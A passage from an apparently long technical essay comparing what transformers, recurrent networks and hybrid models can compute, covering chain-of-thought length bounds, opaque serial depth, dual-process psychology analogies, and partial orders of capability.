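| Middle digit of the product of two N-digit binary numbers | N | N log N |
| Median of N numbers | N | N |
| Whether a path connects two points in a network of one-way links | The length of the list of links | The length of the list of links |

A single head can check whether all the bits are 1 without a chain. It attends to a 0 if there is one, and the whole input determines which position that is. So the fact that every bit matters and each head attends to one position isn't enough to show that parity needs a long chain.

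To prove the bound, Amiri and colleagues show that fixing some of the input bits can keep every attention head from attending to most of the others, so that each number in the network depends on only a few of the remaining bits. If the chain is much shorter than the input, fixing a few more bits determines every token in it, including the answer, while most of the input is still free to vary. Changing any one of those free bits changes the parity, so a chain that short can't compute it correctly for every input.

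The first three tasks in the table are all in TC0, so we can't tell from circuit depth that they need long chains. This type of transformer needs no chain for regular languages in AC0, but for all other regular languages the chain must grow in proportion to the input length. The bounds apply to the hardest inputs of each length, and nobody has shown that they hold for softmax attention. In principle, a softmax transformer can compute parity in one pass, although trained ones usually fail on long inputs.

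Amiri and colleagues trained transformers to compute the parity of strings of up to 500 bits. The models succeeded if the chain of thought recorded the parity after every second or third bit, and tended to fail if it skipped more. On multiplication without a chain, they often got the first and last digits right and the middle ones wrong.

The chain of thought also has to contain intermediate results. Amiri and colleagues proved that if a hard-attention transformer writes only dots before answering a parity question, the number of dots must grow faster than any fixed power of the input length. Each dot allows more parallel computation, but it doesn't carry a result from the network's last layer back to its first.

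Extra tokens can help a model even when they are only filler. Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025), in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, inserted spaces, full stops and other fillers into prompts just before the word "Answer:". Without any special training, the small model SmolLM2 gained up to 12.4 percentage points on multiple-choice questions. Larger models gained less, and accuracy collapsed when the filler ran past about a thousand tokens. An improvement from extra tokens therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has reasoned in steps.

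### Serial depth in actual networks

The theorems describe how a transformer's abilities grow with the input, but they don't give a figure for a particular model. Counting layers is a crude substitute, because one layer may perform much more computation than another. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose a circuit-based measure in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*.

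Each gate in the circuits either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a simple function to one number. A network's depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function and whose size is at most polynomial in the number of weights. Without this size limit, a giant table of answers could give almost any network a small depth. *Opaque* serial depth is the length of the longest computation between two human-readable points, such as one written token and the next.

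They illustrate the calculation with a small network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units, and one output.

| Part of the network | Operations in sequence | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | Multiply the input by a weight, then set negative results to zero | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Second hidden layer | Multiply by weights, add four numbers in pairs, then set negative results to zero | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 |
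| Output | Multiply by weights, then add four numbers in pairs | 1 + 2 = 3 |

The total is 9. The four units in a layer work at the same time, so widening a layer adds depth only through the sums, which need one more round each time the number of terms doubles.

Finding the shallowest circuit for a large model is not feasible, but any circuit that performs the model's computation gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated such bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models in terms of T, the number of tokens in the text.

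| Model | Upper bound on depth | At the maximum text length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

Doubling the text adds only 20 to the bound on depth for the largest model, but a chain of a thousand written tokens multiplies the available depth by about a thousand, to as much as 11.7 million.

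A model with more weights can have less depth. A *mixture-of-experts* model has many alternative blocks of weights in each layer but uses only a few of them for each token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used an automatic calculator that gives somewhat looser bounds, and found a depth of 4,096 for such a model with 91 billion weights, compared with 11,268 for the 12-billion-weight Gemma.

They also compared designs by how the longest unreadable computation grows. Here L is the number of layers, D the length of the network's vectors, and C the number of steps in a chain of thought.

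| Design | Opaque serial depth grows as |
|---|---|
| Transformer that writes its chain of thought as text | L (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) log D |
| Transformer that feeds vectors back to itself instead of words | L C (log T + log D) |
| Model with a lasting memory that people cannot read | No limit in these terms |

In a recurrent network, a computation can move up through the layers or along the text, which is why L and T add. If a transformer feeds back vectors, a computation can go through all the layers again at every step, so L and C multiply, assuming that people cannot interpret the vectors. A scale based on opaque depth would therefore put the last three designs above an ordinary transformer, even if it reached the same answers by writing more.

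One weakness of the bound as a measure of sophistication is that Brown-Cohen and colleagues can calculate it from the design alone, so a Gemma model with random weights has the same figure as a trained one. Whether a network accomplishes anything in the number of successive steps its depth allows depends on its weights.

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) applies similar reasoning to progress in AI, arguing that some important problems consist of steps that depend on one another, so parallel hardware alone will not solve them and models will need more serial computation. The formal argument assumes that P contains problems which no circuit of slowly growing depth can solve, which is widely believed but unproven. The paper also acknowledges that the argument covers only the general case. Typical instances of a hard problem may have parallel shortcuts, and for the hardest problems the total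 amount of computation may matter more than its order.

Researchers define "serial" differently. Li and colleagues call the five-object shell game inherently serial because it is probably outside TC0. Under the definition in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, the game is parallel because a circuit can combine the swaps in pairs.

### Two kinds of thinking

In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described two modes of thought. System 1 is quick, automatic and nearly effortless, as when someone notices that a face is angry. System 2 is slow and demands attention, as when someone multiplies 17 by 24. The two can give different answers, as in a well-known puzzle where a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents. The correct answer is 5 cents, because if the ball cost 10 cents,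 the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20.

Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich offered a narrower definition in 2013, under which Type 2 processing needs working memory, the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about. Type 2 processing also lets people explore a supposition without confusing it with what they believe. Type 1 processing does not need working memory and runs automatically once triggered. Evans and Stanovich treat differences in speed, awareness and accuracy as typical of the two types, but not as part of the definition.

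A forward pass resembles the fast process because it has a fixed number of stages, does much of its work in parallel and takes no longer over a hard question than an easy one. A chain of thought goes one step at a time, can continue for as long as necessary and keeps its results where later steps can use them.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, use this comparison to explain human behaviour. They model a person as something like a language model that continues patterns learned from its culture. In their account, intuition is a short chain of thought and deliberation is a long one, and the effort of a decision is the length of the chain. The same network produces both, so no separate reasoning system is needed.

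The model neatly explains experiments in which people remember a string of digits while answering questions. Rehearsing the digits keeps interrupting the chain, so only short chains are completed. Leibo and colleagues cite a 2007 study of moral judgement by Gutierrez and Giner-Sorolla, in which people under this kind of memory load made the same judgements but stopped giving the usual justifications.

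In *Exploring System 1 and 2 communication for latent reasoning in LLMs*, Coda-Forno, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model benefits from a separate module for slow thinking. They connected a small language model to a second network that sent it vectors to help with the next words, and compared this pair with a single model given the same number of extra vectors. With GPT-2 as the base, the pair averaged 48.5% on five standard tests and the single model 48.1%, although the pair had about twice as many weights. With the newer Qwen-3, the pair was well ahead on those tests, at 49.4% against 40.7%. But more vectors brought little improvement on reasoning tasks, and the researchers concluded that the second network mostly added computation. This is compatible with the view that one network can do both fast and slow thinking.

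Researchers disagree about which system a language model resembles. Coda-Forno and colleagues write that people often see language models as fluent but not truly deliberative, like System 1. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, calls them "quintessential" System 2 machines because they produce text token by token, and reserves System 1 for models that output a decision in one or a few passes. By that standard, a chatbot that replies "10 cents" without any working would count as deliberating, because its reply is several tokens long. The disagreement is partly about whether a token counts as a whole thought or only part of one.

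### Where the comparison breaks down

The bat-and-ball puzzle shows that slow thinking differs from serial depth. Finding the answer takes a subtraction and a division by two, and even the smallest Gemma model is deep enough for thousands of operations in a single pass. People need to deliberate in order to notice that the first answer that comes to mind is wrong, not because the calculation is long.

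David Melnikoff and John Bargh challenged the two-part division in 2018. Theories of this kind usually treat one process as unconscious, unintentional, efficient and hard to control, and the other as the opposite. Melnikoff and Bargh argued that nobody has shown that these features occur together, and that many processes combine them differently. An experienced typist, for example, means to type a word but pays no attention to which finger moves. If the features vary independently, serial depth can match at most one of them.

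That same year, several defenders of dual-process theory, including Evans and Stanovich, replied that Melnikoff and Bargh had attacked a view serious researchers no longer held. They held that the theory needs only one defining difference between the two types of thinking, and that the other features can vary. The reply is fair to their own work, but it also removes much of the appeal of the comparison with AI. If slow, serial thinking need not be conscious, careful or correct, then a long chain of thought is not evidence of those qualities.

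The psychologist Wim De Neys, who joined that defence, has raised a different problem. People who answer "10 cents" tend to be less confident than people who answer a similar question without a trap, as if they had sensed that something was wrong. In other experiments, participants had to answer at once while remembering a pattern, and could then take their time over a second answer. Many who got the second answer right had also got the first one right. De Neys concludes that intuition can often produce the logical answers that theorists used to attribute only to deliberation.

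This finding is compatible with Leibo and colleagues' model, in which the puzzle may activate both "10 cents" and the start of the correct equation. When neither continuation is clearly more probable, the person experiences the uncertainty as conflict, and deliberation is a learned habit for resolving it. They add that with enough practice, a sequence of logical steps can become automatic and take little effort. On this account, the length of a chain of steps is not a reliable sign of how deliberate or sophisticated the reasoning is.

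A transformer that finds the parity of a thousand bits by writing out its steps applies the same trivial rule a thousand times. It keeps its record if the next bit is 0 and reverses it if the bit is 1. Counting written steps ranks this above most things an expert does at a glance. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a transformer that chose chess moves without searching ahead, rating each legal move in one pass. It reached a rating of 2895 against people in fast online games, about the level of a grandmaster.

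Human perception is similarly shallow and capable. In 1996 Simon Thorpe, Denis Fize and Catherine Marlot showed people photographs for 20 milliseconds and asked whether they contained an animal. Brain activity for pictures with and without animals began to differ after about 150 milliseconds. If each stage of neurons needs around ten milliseconds to respond, only about fifteen stages could have run in sequence by then.

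A defender can answer that the serial work happened earlier. Ruoss and colleagues trained their network on the judgements of Stockfish, a chess program that searches through many possible continuations. People also need years of practice to see a good move at once. Learning stores the results of slow computation for a fast process to use. This explains how a shallow process can be capable, but it weakens the case for ranking processes by depth, since a single pass may now do what once took a long search.

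The amount of writing also doesn't predict the quality of an answer. Leibo and colleagues discuss experiments by Dan Kahan and others, in which people interpreted a table of figures about gun control and crime. The correct calculation led to the opposite conclusion from a quick reading. When the calculation went against their politics, people who were good with numbers could use their skill to explain it away, building a long, clever chain of thought to support a conclusion they had already reached.

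Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, report a pattern that looks similar in language models from 2024 and 2025. The models read stories and had to work out what one character thinks another believes. On the test with the most levels of belief, OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8% at its lowest setting for reasoning effort and 69.3% at its highest. DeepSeek-R1's errors clustered in answers of about 8,000 to 10,000 characters.

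This may be partly because a length limit cut some answers short. Gong and colleagues capped answers at 2,048 tokens, or roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English, wherever the settings allowed it. When they made the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B stop after 1,500 tokens and give an answer, its accuracy rose from 48.1% to 70.6%, as one would expect if it had been reaching the cap before it could answer.

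In the formal theory, abilities are nested, so a transformer that may write more can still solve everything it could solve before. But in their tests, Qwen3-32B answered 49 of the hardest questions correctly only when it reasoned at length, and another 39 only when it did not. Longer reasoning therefore made the model miss questions it could otherwise answer, although the cap may account for some of these misses too.

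### What serial depth leaves out

Some computations are extremely long but have no apparent connection with thought. For example, a program can square a number a million times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by a large number whose factors nobody knows. Cryptographers believe there is no shortcut, so the squarings must be done one after another. The computation has great serial depth, but the program needs no beliefs or goals, and there is no reason to suppose it is aware of anything.

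For Morgan, an animal at the highest level grasps the relation between the latch and the gate, and counting the steps in its reasoning doesn't tell us what those steps are about. Evans and Stanovich's definition similarly requires someone exploring a supposition to keep it separate from what they believe. A chain of thought can do this in a few words, such as "suppose the ball costs 10 cents", but a parity chain never does, however long it is.

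The most defensible version of the comparison therefore concerns working memory. A chain of thought gives later passes access to earlier results, and removing too much of it causes failures on tasks that depend on those results but not on others. Amiri and colleagues left out most of the steps in the parity chain, much as a psychologist might occupy people's working memory by making them rehearse digits. If the comparison holds, practice should turn a slow process into a fast one only when the task is shallow enough. For example, a hard-attention transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot compute parity on long strings without writing out intermediate steps, however much it is trained.

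Human working memory holds only about four items, and they fade unless the person attends to them. A model's chain of thought may contain thousands of tokens, all of which remain available to every later pass. In this respect it is more like pencil and paper than working memory. Pencil and paper help people with long calculations whether or not the calculations need any insight.

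## Transformers and recurrent networks that cannot be ranked

A transformer can consult any part of its input at any time, while a recurrent network reads each item once and keeps only an internal state of fixed size. Each design can do something the other cannot, so a scale that places one design above another only when it can do everything the other can do cannot rank them.

### Copying a long string

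Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, compared the two designs on a simple task, repeating a string of random symbols. Their fixed-state networks included *state-space models* such as Mamba, which are newer recurrent networks that can be trained efficiently because their updates are easy to run in parallel.

A fixed-state network must fail at this task once the string is long enough, however well engineers train it. After it has read the string, everything it writes depends only on its state. If the state can take S different values, the network can write at most S different copies. An alphabet of D symbols gives $D^L$ strings of length L, so for a random string:

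$$\text{chance of a perfect copy} \le \frac{S}{D^L}$$

For example, a state of 1,000 32-bit numbers holds 32,000 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 15.6 bits, so the state can store 2,050 random tokens. With 2,051 tokens, the network can copy the string perfectly at most about once in 40,000 attempts, and each further token divides that chance by 50,000. Adding weights does not help, because the weights are the same for every string.

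A transformer still has the string in its input, so it does not need to store it. Jelassi and colleagues constructed a two-layer transformer that copies by looking up the last few symbols it has written. If these are QXRTB, it finds QXRTB in the original and writes the symbol that follows. This can fail only if the same run of symbols occurs twice. In a random string of 300 letters, the chance that some run of five occurs twice is below 1%. Slightly longer runs are enough for much longer strings, so the transformer's size only has to grow with the logarithm of the string's length.

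Transformers seem to learn this method. When the researchers inserted a repeated run in the string, a trained transformer handled runs of up to four letters but did worse with runs of five or more. When trained on strings of up to 300 letters, transformers also needed about a hundredth as many examples as the best fixed-state network.

Jelassi and colleagues found the difference in existing language models too, when they gave the models a phone book and asked for one person's number. With 70 or more entries, the smallest transformer (410 million weights) did better than the largest Mamba model (2.8 billion). Yet the Mamba models were generally slightly better than transformers of the same size at predicting ordinary text. Memory size cannot explain the whole gap, because the large Mamba models also did badly at copying passages that their states had enough bits to hold.

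A small change to the task can remove the transformer's advantage. In one version, the model read a string, then a short run of letters from it, and had to write what followed that run in the string. Fixed-state networks trained on strings of up to 30 letters did poorly on longer ones, since they would have had to store the whole string. When the short run came first, they were perfect on longer strings, because they could check for the run while reading.

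One could object that the comparison is unfair, because a transformer's memory grows with its input. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, calculate that for a text of about 32,000 tokens, a standard attention layer stores 485 times as much as the recurrent layer in their model. Jelassi and colleagues reply that any system that copies random strings needs memory in proportion to their length, and that transformers need little more than that. The objection still matters for a scale of minds, because the copying test partly measures how much storage the designers allowed.

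### Lookup and brackets

In *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures*, Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues (2024) proved similar limits for both designs by imagining two people, Alice and Bob, who share the work of running a network.

In the lookup task, a network reads N symbols and then a number, and must output the symbol at that position. Suppose Alice has the symbols and Bob has the number. Alice runs a recurrent network on her symbols and sends Bob its state, and Bob finishes the run. Bob could have any number, so the state must contain enough information to recover the symbol at every position. It therefore needs about N bits, whatever rule the network uses to update it.

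A one-layer transformer can do the task with a width (the length of its vectors) that grows only with the logarithm of N. It marks each position with its own vector, and attention picks the position whose vector matches the requested number. Short vectors can distinguish many positions because, although at most k vectors can be exactly perpendicular to one another in k dimensions, the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with k.

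The opposite result concerns strings of round and square brackets, nested at most two deep. A small recurrent network can decide whether such a string is well formed, because the task takes only a small finite-state automaton. A one-layer transformer needs a width that grows almost in proportion to the string's length. The proof splits the string between Alice, who has the symbols in the odd positions, and Bob, who has those in the even ones. Attention is a weighted average, so each can add up their own share and exchange only the totals. But in a string such as [][](), Alice has all the opening brackets and Bob all the closing ones, and they have to check that every pair matches. The totals must therefore carry more information as the string gets longer, so the transformer must get wider.

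Bhattamishra and colleagues trained networks on both tasks. A one-layer transformer of width 64 soon learned lookup almost perfectly, while recurrent networks with up to six layers and a width of 256 did worse on strings of more than 100 symbols. On brackets, a one-layer transformer of width 256 was nearly perfect up to 100 symbols but did poorly on longer strings. A recurrent network of width 64 handled strings of 400. The proofs apply to longer strings than these. For a recurrent network whose state holds 128 64-bit numbers, the lookup limit begins at about 8,000 symbols, so the failures at a few hundred must come from training.

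A two-layer transformer can handle these brackets, so the task separates recurrent networks only from one-layer transformers. State tracking, by contrast, apparently limits transformers with any fixed number of layers.

### Recurrence that loses the order

A single-layer nonlinear recurrent network can recognise any regular language, so it can follow the shell game with five objects through any number of swaps. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer can do this in a single pass for every number of swaps. State-space models also update a state at every step, but *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* proves that the best-known ones, S4 and Mamba, are confined to TC0 like transformers.

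The reason lies in how they update the state. If $x_i$ is the new item and $h_i$ the state after reading it, the rule is:

$$h_i = A_i h_{i-1} + B_i x_i$$

The matrix $A_i$ determines how the old state carries over, and $B_i$ determines what the new item adds. Because the rule is linear, a computer can multiply many of the matrices together in parallel, without waiting for the state at each step. S4 uses the same matrix every time. Mamba uses a new one for each item, but the matrix is diagonal, so it only multiplies each number in the state by a separate factor. The order of these factors doesn't change their product, whereas the outcome of a series of swaps depends on the order. TC0 circuits can compute the matrix products in both S4 and Mamba, but no known TC0 circuit can multiply a long series of arbitrary matrices.

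The paper tests this with three puzzles, each with 60 possible states. In one, a network has to add numbers and keep the remainder after division by 60, so order does not matter. Order matters in the other two, but only one of them, a version of the five-object game, is complete for NC1. A single-layer nonlinear network learned all three puzzles at every length tested. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers for longer sequences on both puzzles where order matters, even though TC0 circuits can solve one of them. The circuit class therefore explains only part of these models' difficulty.

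Adding a nonlinear operation to each update removes the limit, but it makes the network much harder to train in parallel. The alternative is a better choice of matrices. A recurrent layer called DeltaNet changes the state along one chosen direction at each step. With a state of two numbers, (a, b), the largest change in the original version can replace both with their average, which erases the difference between them. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (2024) allows a change twice as large:

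$$\begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} a \\ b \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac{a+b}{2} \\ \tfrac{a+b}{2} \end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} a \\ b \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} b \\ a \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix on the right swaps the two numbers. In a longer state, different directions give different swaps, and the order of the swaps affects the result, as the shell game requires. The layer is still linear, so computers can process it in parallel.

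*Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) reports that these modified networks learned to follow variables through records of Python sessions that only occasionally revealed a value. Transformers failed even when the records revealed values often. But the modified networks also seem limited when a swap happens only with some probability. Tracking the probabilities exactly then requires rescaling them after each new piece of evidence, and rescaling is not linear. Nonlinear networks may therefore still have an advantage over the linear ones that imitate them.

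### Where the two formal scales cross

The Chomsky hierarchy and the circuit classes rank some tasks in opposite orders, so each scale fits either transformers or recurrent networks and misplaces the other.

| Task | Chomsky hierarchy | Circuits | One pass of a transformer | Recurrent network with a fixed state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow five swapped objects | Regular | Complete for NC1 | Not at every length, if TC0 and NC1 differ | Yes |
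| Recognise $A^nB^nC^n$ | Context-sensitive | AC0 | Yes | No |
| Check that the second half of a string repeats the first | Context-sensitive | AC0 | Yes | No |

The transformer's success with $A^nB^nC^n$ follows from a result in the survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta. Transformers whose attention averages over tied positions can recognise any language definable in first-order logic with counting. A formula in this logic can define $A^nB^nC^n$ by requiring that no A follows a B or C, that no B follows a C, and that the three letters are equally common. An attention head can compute each letter's share of the string, for comparison, by giving every position the same weight.

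Bhattamishra and colleagues show how a two-layer transformer can check whether the second half of a string repeats the first, which is the repeat grammar that baboons did not learn in the touchscreen experiment. At each position in the second half, the first layer fetches the symbol from half a string earlier and compares the two. The second layer looks for any mismatch. A recurrent network needs a state that grows in proportion to the string's length to do the same check. A state that grows only with the logarithm of the length would let it count the letters in $A^nB^nC^n$, but not check for a repeat.

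A recurrent network with a fixed state has a definite place in the Chomsky hierarchy, since it can recognise the regular languages and nothing else, but the transformer has no such place. Its success with $A^nB^nC^n$ would put it in the context-sensitive class, but that class also includes the five-object game, at which it fails. Putting it below the regular class would explain that failure but not its successes.

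Circuit classes, conversely, suit transformers but not recurrent networks. A recurrent network can solve a problem that is complete for NC1, but it cannot check whether the second half of a string repeats the first, a problem in the smaller class AC0.

### Partial orders

One could rank system X at least as high as system Y if X can do everything Y can. Every system then ranks at least as high as itself, and if X ranks at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, then X ranks at least as high as Z. Two systems that each rank at least as high as the other can do the same things, so they share a level. Mathematicians call an order with these properties a *partial order*. It is a *total order*, or ladder, if every pair of systems can also be compared.

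If people are ranked by the languages they speak, someone who speaks French and Japanese ranks above someone who speaks only French. But if one person speaks only French and another only Japanese, neither ranks above the other. The same holds for a recurrent network with a fixed state and a single pass of a transformer, assuming that TC0 and NC1 differ, because each can compute something the other cannot.

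Nesting fails when each system can do something the other cannot. One may be able to find a name among thousands but not follow a few dozen swaps, and the reverse may be true of the other. Morgan's argument relies on nesting, so it does not apply to such a pair.

The canon also gives no guidance on how to explain a system's behaviour. Suppose a model reads a computer program and correctly states the final value of a variable x. It may have updated a record of x line by line, or it may have looked up the last line that gives x a value. The canon favours the lower process, but neither of these is lower than the other. An experimenter can still find out which one the model uses by testing it on programs that only swap variables. In these programs, the last line that mentions x does not contain its value, so looking up that line would not be enough.

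### Hybrids as a common upper level

The most natural reply is that a system could have both abilities. *Hybrid* models mix attention layers with recurrent ones, and several companies have released hybrid large language models, including Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear. Such a model would rank above both transformers and recurrent networks, and might serve as the next level of the hierarchy.

Merrill and colleagues proved that a hybrid of attention and recurrent layers can solve problems that neither a transformer nor a recurrent network can solve alone. Their example is a program that contains a list of bits and five variables, each holding a position in the list. The program swaps the variables' values many times and then reads the bit at the position held by the first variable. Attention alone cannot track the swaps (again assuming that TC0 and NC1 differ), and recurrence alone cannot store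 a long list. A hybrid can use recurrent layers to track the swaps and then attention to find the bit. It can also fetch the five bits first and then track how the swaps move them.

They trained small networks on this task and on its two parts. The recurrent layers were DeltaNet layers that could perform swaps.

| Task | Transformer | Recurrent network | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a variable after a series of swaps | Gets worse quickly with more swaps | Near perfect | Near perfect |
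| Bit at a given position in a list | Near perfect | 83% with 64 bits, 68% with 128 | Perfect |
| Follow the swaps, then find the bit | Gets worse with length | Gets worse with length | Near perfect |

When the researchers removed the recurrent layers' ability to swap, the hybrid still found single bits perfectly. But its score fell to 36% on 128 swaps (chance is 20%) and to 57% on the combined task (chance is 50%).

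*Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (Steifer, 2026) proves a similar separation without assuming that TC0 and NC1 differ. In the paper's task, a model reads a string of bits and a position. It must report the bit at that position if the string has an even number of 1s, and the opposite bit if the number is odd. For 10110 and position 2, the bit is 0 and there are three 1s, so the answer is 1.

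A hybrid can answer in a single pass, but a transformer of fixed precision has to write a chain of thought whose length grows at least as fast as some power of the input length. This result requires fixed precision because some softmax transformers with more precision can determine parity in one pass. If a recurrent network reads n bits before it reads the position, it needs a state of at least n − 1 bits, because different strings lead to at least $2^{n-1}$ different sets of answers. Writing more text does not help, since that text can depend only on the information in the state.

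Hybrids also do well at full size. Merrill and colleagues built one with 7 billion weights by taking the transformer Olmo 3 and replacing the attention layers that covered only recent text with recurrent ones. It matched Olmo 3's score on a standard test of general knowledge after 49% less training text. On a test of using information from long texts, it scored 85.0 against Olmo 3's 70.9 at about 64,000 tokens, but 92.2 against 95.8 at about 4,000 tokens. The hybrid was better overall, but it did not match or beat the transformer on everything, which a strict ranking would require.

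The success of hybrids does not show whether transformers or recurrent networks rank higher. Similarly, someone who speaks both French and Japanese ranks above two people who each speak only one of them, but this does not show which of those two ranks higher.

Hybrids can also be incomparable with transformers if recurrent layers replace attention layers instead of being added to them. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) studies a series of lookups in which each result helps determine where to look next. A transformer with three attention layers can do two such lookups in one pass, but a hybrid with one attention layer cannot, even if 4,096 recurrent layers follow it. However, this hybrid could follow the five-object game at every length, which the transformer apparently could not.

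The theorem has little practical importance because it covers only extremely narrow networks. For two lookups, it applies only when the number of attention heads times the vector length times the bits of precision is at most the 1,024th root of the prompt length. Even if that product were only 2, the prompt would need more than $10^{308}$ tokens. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the task is theoretical and that the implications for real models need testing.

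### When the order does rank two systems

A partial order is still informative about the pairs it ranks. Adding a layer to a transformer never reduces what it can compute, because the new layer can leave its input unchanged. A recurrent network free to use any update rule can compute everything that a linear recurrent network with the same amount of memory can. A hybrid can compute everything that either of the architectures it combines can, if it keeps all of their layers. These rankings hold at least for what each system could compute with some setting of its weights.

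The ranking can also change when the models write a chain of thought. A transformer that writes one as long as its input can recognise every regular language. A recurrent network with a fixed state can recognise only regular languages, so this transformer can recognise everything the network can. Ye and colleagues cite work by Wen and collaborators, who found that, under standard assumptions, recurrent networks remain much weaker than transformers when both use a chain of thought.

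This reply works well for ranking complete systems with no time limit. It is weaker if speed matters, because the recurrent network follows the swaps as it reads them, while the transformer has to write out the arrangements. The reply also shows that a ranking of two designs is incomplete unless it specifies how much each may write.

### One number or several

Giving each system a single score always produces a ranking, but the ranking depends on the measure chosen. Ranking by memory puts transformers above recurrent networks, because transformers can store more of a long input. Ranking by opaque serial depth, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed, puts recurrent networks above transformers on long texts. A ranking by average score across several tests depends on how much weight each test gets.

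A *capacity profile* records each ability separately. For these networks, it might include how many items a system can look up, how many order-dependent changes it can follow, and how much it can write before answering. Systems can be ranked on each entry, since looking up 1,000 items is more than looking up 100. One system ranks above another overall only if it does at least as well on every entry and better on at least one. This is close to Morgan's "method of variation", in which each faculty varies separately.

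A profile of strengths can also explain differences that a single ranking would hide. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) starts from the expectation that transformers will be competitive when the next token repeats earlier text or closes a bracket, and that recurrent layers will help when it depends on a series of updates. If so, which model is better could change from word to word within a document. People have uneven profiles too. Jelassi and colleagues point out that humans can memorise only very short sequences but can translate a whole novel if they can look back at the text.

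The drawback of a profile is that someone has to choose its entries, and the list has no obvious end. The more entries a profile has, the fewer pairs it can rank, because a single reversal makes two systems incomparable. A profile also needs entries for combinations of abilities, since a model might look up items and follow swaps well in separate tests but fail when the lookup depends on the outcome of the swaps. Merrill and colleagues proved that a hybrid can combine these two abilities by switching once between types of layer, but they do not know whether more switches would let it solve more problems.

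A version of the canon could still apply to a profile. A psychologist would avoid crediting a system with a new capacity if capacities already established by other tests could explain its behaviour. This rule would replace the search for the lowest process that explains the behaviour, so it needs no overall ranking. It resembles the exception Morgan added in 1903, which also depends on independent evidence. But the conclusions would depend on the order of the tests. For example, a psychologist would attribute a model's answer about the final value of x to lookup or to state tracking, depending on whether they had first shown that it could look things up or that it could follow swaps.

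## What networks can express and what they learn

The comparisons between transformers and recurrent networks mostly concerned expressive capacity, which is what a design could compute with some setting of its weights. A network's learned capacity, which is what it can compute with the weights that training gives it, may be much less. The standard example is parity, the task of deciding whether a string has an odd number of 1s. A transformer with the right weights can do this for strings of any length, but training uses examples of limited length and hardly ever produces weights that work on much longer strings.

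### Five designs and fifteen tasks

In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) tested whether the hierarchy predicts what networks learn. They trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks from three of its levels. Training strings had at most 40 symbols and test strings had 41 to 500, so a network could do well on the test only if it had learned a procedure that also works on longer strings.

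Delétang and colleagues compared a transformer with four recurrent networks. One was a plain network, and another was an LSTM ("long short-term memory"), which has gates and a separate memory cell. The other two were plain networks that could learn to operate an external memory, a stack in one and a tape in the other. For nine of the tasks, the table gives the percentage of output symbols that the best run got right on the longer strings. Delétang and colleagues counted 90% as success.

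| Task | Level | Guessing | Plain recurrent | LSTM | Transformer | With stack | With tape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the first and last symbols match? | Regular | 50 | 100 | 100 | 96.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Parity | Regular | 50 | 100 | 100 | 52.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Final position after moves around a ring | Regular | 20 | 100 | 100 | 61.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Reverse a string | Context-free | 50 | 62.0 | 60.9 | 62.3 | 100 | 100 |
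| Arithmetic with brackets | Context-free | 20 | 41.3 | 59.2 | 32.5 | 96.1 | 95.4 |
| Write a string twice | Context-sensitive | 50 | 50.3 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 52.8 | 100 |
| Add binary numbers | Context-sensitive | 50 | 50.3 | 55.5 | 54.3 | 52.7 | 100 |
| Multiply binary numbers | Context-sensitive | 50 | 50.0 | 53.1 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 58.5 |
| Sort a list of digits | Context-sensitive | 20 | 27.9 | 99.3 | 91.9 | 78.1 | 70.7 |

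The results for the plain network and the two with external memory roughly match the theory. The plain network succeeded only on regular tasks. Adding a stack let it solve most of the context-free tasks, and adding a tape let it solve several context-sensitive ones. Delétang and colleagues also looked inside these networks and found that the stack network reversed a string as a textbook stack machine would, pushing symbols while reading and popping them while writing, but never pushed anything on parity.

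The transformer and the LSTM fit the hierarchy badly. The transformer failed three of the four regular tasks but could sort digits, a context-sensitive task that only requires counting how often each digit appears. The networks' abilities also don't nest the way the hierarchy's classes do. A machine with a rewritable tape can sort digits, but the tape network did worse at it than the LSTM, which has no tape.

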